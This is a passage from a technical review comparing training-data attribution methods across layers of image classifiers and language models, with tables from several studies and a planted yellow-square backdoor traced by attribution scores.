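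One test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the probabilities that the stand-in and the network gave to the correct class. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of test images that both models put in the same order by this probability, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Similarity measure | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Gradients over all parameters | 0.776 |
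| The same gradients, compressed | 0.737 |
| The same gradients, without dividing by their lengths | 0.658 |
| Features from several layers | 0.768 |
| Final features | 0.630 |

The whole-network stand-in agreed with the network on about 89 per cent of pairs, and the final-feature stand-in on about 82 per cent. Much of this advantage disappears without the division by length, so it doesn't come only from covering more layers. Another compressed gradient measure, which adds the logits before differentiating, reached only 0.407. All these results come from a single trained network.

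The final features contain all the information needed to compute the network's output, despite their lower τ. The head uses only these features, so a linear model on them could reproduce the output exactly. Engel and colleagues divided the features by their length and fitted the stand-in to the training labels instead of the network's outputs, and either choice could have lowered the agreement. They acknowledge that even a close match doesn't guarantee that the two models reach their predictions in the same way. A close match also can't show which training images the network would have needed.

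Engel and colleagues give another reason why displaying only the top few training images may mislead. When they used whole-network gradients, those few contributed little to a prediction compared with the thousands ranked below them.

### Tracing a planted cause

In their most informative experiment, they poisoned a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images by adding a yellow square and changing the label to one target class. A 21-layer convolutional network trained on this data learned to give the target label to images with a yellow square. The cause of these predictions is known without retraining, because a network trained without the squares would have had no examples linking them to the target class.

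Engel and colleagues then took the CIFAR-10 test images, both with and without an added square. For each one, they found the five most similar training images and flagged the test image if at least three were poisoned. Using whole-network gradients, they flagged every image with a square (the recall), and 99.99 per cent of the images they flagged had one (the precision). Compressed gradients did practically as well and took 9 minutes to compute instead of 50 hours.

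Final features failed, although the published figures look wrong. The table lists a precision of 1.65 per cent and a recall of 50.61 per cent. With equal numbers of test images with and without squares, a method that catches half the squares has a precision of at least 33 per cent, even if it also flags every clean image. The figures would be consistent if the two columns were swapped, in which case final features caught fewer than 2 per cent of the squares and half of the images they flagged were clean. On either reading they were useless for this task, whereas features from several layers worked almost as well as gradients.

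Engel and colleagues suspect neural collapse, the tendency of a network to give all the images in a class nearly the same final features. If clean and poisoned images of the target class end up close together, the nearest neighbours of a test image with a square may be mostly clean. The same loss of detail would explain the weak results on cats and trucks. But the experiment tested only feature similarity. Last-layer TracIn also multiplies by the errors at earlier checkpoints, when clean and poisoned images may have differed more, so it might have done better.

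### Uses that survive the restriction

An engineer who wants training images of the same class as a test image can safely use the last layer, though plain feature similarity does this as well and needs no gradients. The last layer is also reasonable for finding label errors, because mislabelled images leave a strong signal in the head's gradients. It makes sense to include early checkpoints in that search and to compare the result with sorting by loss. The lower layers contain information about differences within a class, and about the source of a backdoor like the yellow square, that the final features have largely lost.

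The tests do not establish how well a last-layer score predicts the effect of one training image on one prediction when the encoder was also trained on that image.

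## Retraining experiments that compare layers in language models

The most direct test of last-layer attribution is to compute the same kind of score from different layers of one network, then retrain the network to see which scores were right. Researchers have done this mainly with language models. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues found that TracIn worked much better on a model's first layer than on its last. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested larger models and usually got the best results from layers in between. In both studies, ordinary TracIn scores from the last layer did badly.

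These results are relevant to image classifiers because the text models also end in a linear head, so the algebra of the head is the same. But a language model's first layer is a table of word embeddings, with one row of numbers for each word or word fragment, and each text uses only the rows for its own words. An image network's first layer applies the same filters to every photograph. Most of these text models also start from pretrained weights, so fine-tuning may change their encoders less than training from scratch changes an image network's. The findings about the head are therefore more likely to apply to image classifiers than the findings about which other layer works best.

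### Cancellation in a small news classifier

Yeh and colleagues blame the last layer's weakness on cancellation. Training examples can have large gradients on a parameter that oppose each other, so the parameter barely moves. Each example then gets a large TracIn score from a parameter that played little part in what the model learned. Their cancellation ratio for a set of weights W is

C(W) = (Σₜ Σᵢ ηₜ ‖∂L(zᵢ)/∂Wₜ‖) / (Σₜ ‖Wₜ₊₁ − Wₜ‖),

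where t runs over checkpoints, i runs over training examples and the double bars mean length. If two examples have gradients of +5 and −4 on a single weight and the learning rate is 1, the summed lengths are 9 but the weight moves by only 1, so the ratio is 9.

They first measured this on a small convolutional network that sorts AGnews news items into four topics with 87 per cent accuracy. Its 102 biases, the constants added in its layers, had a ratio of 16,789, compared with 2,555 for its weights. Nearly every training example has a gradient on a bias, but a weight has none when its input is zero. Leaving the biases out of TracIn improved DEL+ from −0.036 to −0.065 and DEL− from 0.011 to 0.046. In an image classifier's head, the bias adds 1 to the feature product f · f′, so it changes a pair's score by e · e′ however different the two photographs look. With 2,048 features, this change may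 be a small part of the score, but the bias is easy to leave out.

Yeh and colleagues then computed TracIn separately from each of several layers, without the biases. Gradient similarity in the table is the average cosine between the gradients of pairs of test examples.

| Layer | Gradient similarity | Cancellation ratio | DEL+ | DEL− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
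| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | – | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

Removing the opponents identified using the last layer lowered the score of the correct class, so on balance those examples had been raising it. Using the first layer alone worked about as well as using all the layers together.

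The case that cancellation causes this pattern is weaker. The third layer has the highest ratio, not the last, and four layers of one network are too few to separate cancellation from everything else that changes with depth. The similarities don't support the explanation either, because gradients that point the same way add up. If many gradients of equal length have an average cosine of c, the length of their sum is about √c times the sum of their lengths. This factor is 19 per cent for the first layer and 48 per cent for the last, which would mean less cancellation in the last layer. The similarities do suggest that the last layer treats different texts alike, and a score that is similar for every pair of texts can't identify the ones that matter.

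Discounting a weight because it stayed still can also be a mistake. If half the training examples push a weight up and the other half push it down, deleting some examples from one half will make it move, so a large score for those examples may be correct. The ratio can't distinguish such a weight from one that is irrelevant to the prediction.

Yeh and colleagues argue that cancellation is most severe for parameters that most training examples use. Every photograph uses the filters in the first convolutional layer of an image network, so cancellation, if it matters, isn't a reason to prefer that layer.

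### Tracing influence through individual words

For larger models, Yeh and colleagues developed TracIn-WE, which applies TracIn to the word embeddings. BERT-base, a widely used language model, has 23 million embedding parameters, but a text has no gradient on the embeddings of words it doesn't contain, so only words that the training text and the test text share contribute to the score. For each shared word, the method takes the dot product of the two texts' gradients on that word's embedding, then adds up the results.

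The gradients on word embeddings carry information about meaning, as well as about which words two sentences share. By the chain rule, the gradient on a word's embedding passes back through all the layers above, so it depends on how the network uses the word in that sentence. The word "not" gave a gradient product of 0.34 for two sentences that both use it to deny liking something, but −0.05 when one of the sentences used it in the phrase "not only". The chain rule also applies to image networks, so gradients on their low layers can carry high-level information even if those layers' outputs don't.

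Texts with no ordinary words in common still share the markers that the model adds at the start and end of every input. To test how much these markers help, Yeh and colleagues considered only the 5,000 of 50,000 training comments that overlapped least with the test comment. With the embeddings fixed during training, TracIn-WE reached a DEL+ of −0.018, against −0.006 for last-layer TracIn. When they let the embeddings train, they found no influential comments in this set with any of the methods they tried.

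In the main experiments, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models on 50,000 randomly chosen training texts for toxic comments and another 50,000 for news topics. For toxic comments, they chose 40 test comments, removed between 10 and 100 of the top-ranked training comments for each, and retrained ten times for each number removed. The table gives DEL+ followed by DEL−.

| Method | BERT, toxic comments | BERT, news topics | RoBERTa, toxic comments |
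|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer influence function | −0.008, 0.014 | −0.018, 0.033 | −0.011, 0.023 |
| Representer points | −0.008, 0.021 | −0.016, 0.028 | −0.004, 0.012 |
| Last-layer TracIn | −0.013, 0.023 | −0.021, 0.028 | 0.001, 0.003 |
| TracIn-WE | −0.100, 0.149 | −0.166, 0.130 | −0.030, 0.033 |

The BERT differences are many times larger than their standard deviations, which are all below 0.01. The gap was similar in a third BERT experiment, on whether one sentence implies another. A version of TracIn-WE that keeps only the ten words with the largest gradients in each text scored −0.198, and last-layer TracIn scored 0.006. The RoBERTa result is less certain because its standard deviations are around 0.02, about as large as TracIn-WE's lead over the last-layer influence function.

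The last layer's features explain its failure more convincingly than cancellation does. Yeh and colleagues kept the two loss terms of last-layer TracIn but replaced the similarity of the feature vectors with TF-IDF, a simple measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. On toxic comments, DEL+ improved from −0.013 to −0.067. Since the loss terms hadn't changed, the problem was in the features, which had lost details that distinguish one comment from another. Last-layer rankings also depended heavily on loss. On average, 49 of the top 100 training comments for a test comment were also in the top 100 by the loss term alone, while only 22 were in the top 100 by feature similarity. TF-IDF didn't help in the sentence-pair task, where a single "not" can reverse the answer.

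Yeh and colleagues took 40 test comments that BERT had misclassified and tried to correct each mistake by removing 50 opponents from the training data and retraining. This worked 73 per cent of the time when the opponents were chosen by the version of TracIn-WE with ten words per text, and 33 per cent of the time when they were chosen by the last-layer influence function. Retraining without removing anything corrected 30 per cent of the mistakes, so using the last-layer scores made almost no difference.

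Yeh and colleagues did not test images. Their criticism may not apply when an engineer fine-tunes only the last layer, because the training data then affects the model only through that layer.

### Removing wrong labels from larger models

Vitel and Chhabra tested four language models: RoBERTa-Large, with 355 million parameters, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. They used eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, with up to 4,500 training examples each. The experiment had five steps:

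1. Make 20 per cent of the training labels wrong.
2. Fine-tune the model by training adapters in its attention layers together with the head, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on validation data.
3. Score every training example against 500 validation examples, separately for the word embeddings, each quarter of the attention layers, and the head.
4. Remove the 30 per cent of training examples with the lowest scores.
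5. Fine-tune again from the start and measure accuracy on 500 test examples.

The experiment was repeated with ten random seeds. The table gives win rates for TracIn, meaning how often one part of the network led to higher accuracy than another on the same task and seed.

| Part of the network | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
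| Attention layers, first quarter | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Attention layers, second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Attention layers, third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Attention layers, last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Head | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The early and middle attention layers did best in the three larger models, and the head came last or tied for last in all four. Vitel and Chhabra also tried the cosine between gradients and DataInf, a fast approximation to influence functions. With both methods, the second half of RoBERTa-Large's attention layers did best. With DataInf, its head did better than the first half of those layers.

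On Llama, no setting clearly beat removing 30 per cent of the examples at random. One of the best settings, DataInf on the second quarter of the attention layers, had the same overall win rate as random removal, 0.64. Many of the mislabelled examples received high scores and stayed in the training set. In a follow-up, Vitel and Chhabra did beat random removal by using voting to combine cosine scores from one kind of adapter weight in two middle layers. But they chose the layers that had been best at finding the planted errors, and an engineer couldn't make that choice without already knowing which labels were wrong.

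Cancellation barely predicted which layers would work. Its rank correlation with final accuracy ranged from −0.4 to 0.3 across the models and methods, and most values for the larger models were not statistically significant. Llama's head had an average cancellation ratio of 3.1, compared with 8.4 for the first quarter of its attention layers, yet the head did much worse. However, Vitel and Chhabra measured cancellation at a single checkpoint, while Yeh and colleagues measured it over all of training. A cumulative measure might have predicted somewhat better.

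They also prove that including a parameter with strong cancellation can help separate a mislabelled example from a clean one. Suppose the two examples have gradients of −1 and 2 on one weight, and −3 and 3 on another, where they cancel completely. For a validation example with a gradient of 1 on both weights, the first weight alone gives scores of −1 and 2. Adding the second gives −4 and 5, widening the gap from 3 to 9. But if the validation example's gradient on the second weight is −0.5, both scores become 0.5 and the gap disappears. The theorem shows only that a helpful validation example exists. This is enough to refute a rule that such parameters should always be excluded, but it doesn't show that including them usually helps.

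### Voting instead of averaging

The head's poor results depended partly on how Vitel and Chhabra combined the scores. Analysts usually average a training example's scores over all the validation examples, but Vitel and Chhabra tried a voting scheme. Each validation example that the model classifies correctly gives k votes to the training example with the lowest score, k − 1 to the next lowest, and so on down to zero. They remove the training examples with the most votes first. When they use several layers, they assign votes separately for each layer.

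On Mistral, voting moved head-only TracIn from rank 12 to a tie for rank 1 with ten other settings. Its win rate was 0.75, below the highest of 0.84. The table shows accuracy in per cent on three of the tasks, which are to judge whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), whether a film review is positive (SST-2), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

| What decides which examples go | QNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
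|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 76.9 | 80.8 | 77.9 |
| TracIn on the head, averaged | 71.0 | 74.1 | 75.3 |
| TracIn on the head, voting | 83.8 | 90.3 | 75.4 |
| TracIn on the first 8 attention layers, averaged | 80.4 | 82.0 | 77.7 |
| TracIn on the first 8 attention layers, voting | 83.5 | 89.2 | 80.1 |
| Known label errors, plus some clean examples | 87.1 | 93.8 | 83.4 |

The head did worse than chance on all three tasks under averaging. Under voting, it matched the early layers on two of them, although its gradients were unchanged. So the head's gradients contain information about wrong labels, and averaging can destroy it.

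The algebra of the head suggests that this happens because a mislabelled example's effects largely cancel in an average. A positive film review labelled "negative", for example, has a large error, so it strongly opposes positive validation reviews with similar features, but it also supports the negative ones. Voting counts only the bottom of each validation example's list, where the mislabelled review appears as a strong opponent, and ignores the lists where it ranks high. Vitel and Chhabra also tried adding up each training example's ranks over the correctly classified validation examples. This keeps large scores from dominating but still counts every list in full, and it raised the head's accuracy on QNLI to only 72.3 per cent.

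Averaging also lowered TracIn's accuracy when all the layers were included. On Mistral, averaging gave 72.1 per cent on QNLI and 73.9 per cent on SST-2, almost the same as the head alone, probably because the head's gradients were large enough to dominate the sum. Combining the layers by voting instead raised accuracy to 84.4 and 90.7 per cent. A comparison between the last layer and the whole network may therefore show no difference only because the last layer supplies most of the whole-network score.

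Voting doesn't always help. It lowered accuracy for many of the cosine scores on Mistral, and it sometimes did worse than averaging for RoBERTa and Llama on CoLA and QQP (a test of whether two questions mean the same thing). It also can't improve a score from a single layer for a single prediction, because voting on only one list leaves its order unchanged.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that TracIn performs poorly on the head without a correction. They disagree about whether the word embeddings are the best alternative and whether cancellation explains the difference between layers.

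The studies disagree partly because they tested different things. Yeh and colleagues removed at most 100 of 50,000 toxicity examples, chosen for one test comment, and measured the effect on that comment. Vitel and Chhabra removed 1,350 of 4,500 examples, chosen for a whole validation set, and measured accuracy on the task. A layer can do well in the second test just by finding wrong labels. The share of wrong labels among the removed examples correlated with final accuracy at 0.4 to 0.7 when Vitel and Chhabra averaged the scores. Shared words help find the training comments behind one prediction but are less useful for finding wrong labels, which can occur on texts with any words.

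The choice of test can't explain the whole disagreement. On RoBERTa-Large, the model most like BERT, TracIn did best on the embeddings and worst on the head even in the whole-task test. The order changed with larger models and other attribution methods, so model size and attribution method also matter.

It may matter just as much that Vitel and Chhabra froze the word embeddings but still computed gradients for them. No training example could change the embeddings, so scores based on these gradients measure similarity between examples rather than an effect that passed through that layer. The embeddings didn't have this disadvantage in Yeh and colleagues' main experiments. Yeh and colleagues also used three to five checkpoints from before the loss levelled off, while Vitel and Chhabra used one. Running both tests on the same models, with the same layers free to train, would show how much each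 difference contributes.

Last-layer scores did very badly in the single-prediction test, which is the more relevant test for explaining one prediction of an image classifier. The whole-task test is more relevant to cleaning a dataset, and last-layer scores may be good enough for that if the analyst combines them well.

### Learning how much each layer should count

An analyst doesn't have to choose one layer. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, divide a network's parameters into groups, such as layers, and compute

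score = Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ(z, z′),

where sⱼ is the part of the attribution score that comes from group j and wⱼ is a weight that is never negative. Last-layer attribution is the special case in which the head has a weight of 1 and every other group has 0. Ordinary TracIn gives every group a weight of 1.

The method learns the weights without using any retrained models. For each query, it divides the average of the k highest scores by the length of the vector of all the scores, and it adjusts the weights to make this ratio large. A good score should make a few training examples stand out from the noise. Learning usually takes less than a minute because the method computes each group's scores only once. However, a layer could also produce a large ratio by ranking the same few badly fitted examples first for every query, so retraining is an important check.

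Li and colleagues made this check on two image classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16 (an image network built from attention layers), which they trained on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They learned the weights on 1,000 other photographs and measured LDS on 1,000 more. In a separate test, they corrupted 10 per cent of the labels and ranked the training images by self-influence. The detection score is the chance that a mislabelled image ranks above a correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

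| Network and method | LDS, equal weights | LDS, learned weights | Detection, equal weights | Detection, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TracIn | 0.114 | 0.239 | 0.544 | 0.615 |
| ResNet-18, TRAK | 0.169 | 0.233 | 0.597 | 0.677 |
| ViT-B/16, TracIn | 0.097 | 0.176 | 0.713 | 0.836 |
| ViT-B/16, TRAK | 0.148 | 0.167 | 0.801 | 0.835 |

Reweighting the layers doubled TracIn's LDS on ResNet-18 and brought it level with TRAK, which also uses curvature. This is strong evidence that layers of an image classifier differ in how well they predict the results of retraining, and that giving their gradient products equal weight wastes much of the information. It may also help explain why TracIn did badly in earlier comparisons even when it covered the whole network. But the experiment compares equal weights with learned ones, so it doesn't show how well the head alone would have done.

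Learned layer weights improved results for a language model as well as for classifiers. On GPT-2-small, trained from scratch, they raised the LDS of EK-FAC from 0.151 to 0.183. This suggests that even a good approximation to the curvature doesn't give each layer the right weight.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, and found that the best parameters to use depend on what the analyst wants to trace. They made training images with known subjects, styles and backgrounds, then checked how many of the ten highest-ranked images had contributed the subject of a generated picture. The share was 19 per cent with equal weights and 51 per cent with weights learned to trace other subjects. But the learned weights halved the share that had contributed the style, from 62 to 31 per cent. If image classifiers behave similarly, no single layer will be best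 for every question about a prediction.

### Comparing hidden states instead of gradients

Some methods compare hidden states, the lists of numbers that a layer produces for a text, without using gradients. This corresponds to comparing feature vectors in an image classifier. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested hidden-state similarity alongside gradient methods in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution in language models. The table gives results for Llama-3.1 8B.

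| Method | Finding toxic examples | Finding toxic examples among safe look-alikes | Finding the source of a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Cosine between gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.371 | 0.234 | 0.226 |

The toxicity columns give the area under the precision–recall curve. The last column gives the share of supporting texts among the 50 highest-ranked.

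Hidden states found nearly all the toxic examples at first, but found fewer after Jiao and colleagues added safe refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the toxic examples in style. For facts, the benchmark replaces names in the supporting texts, such as Microsoft with Google, so that a method can't succeed by matching words. With these replacements, on a smaller model, Pythia-1B, the cosine similarity of gradients found 49 per cent of the supporting texts, while hidden states found 38 per cent. Features seem good enough for finding examples of the same broad kind, but less reliable when the important examples differ from others only in detail.

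These are mostly retrieval tests, in which the right answers are known without retraining. When Jiao and colleagues used the scores to choose fine-tuning data for Llama 3 8B, neither approach helped much. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 61.2 per cent with data chosen by hidden states and 58.4 per cent with data chosen by the cosine between gradients. Three random selections averaged 60.2 per cent and ranged from 59.4 to 60.9 per cent, so the lead for hidden states is small.

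The choice of layer matters for hidden states too. Vitel and Chhabra compared states from every attention layer of Qwen and Mistral, along with several gradient methods, on tasks where the relevant training examples belong to the same category as the test example. In these models, which have 28 and 32 attention layers, performance generally peaked around layers 20 to 24 and in most cases fell in the last few layers.
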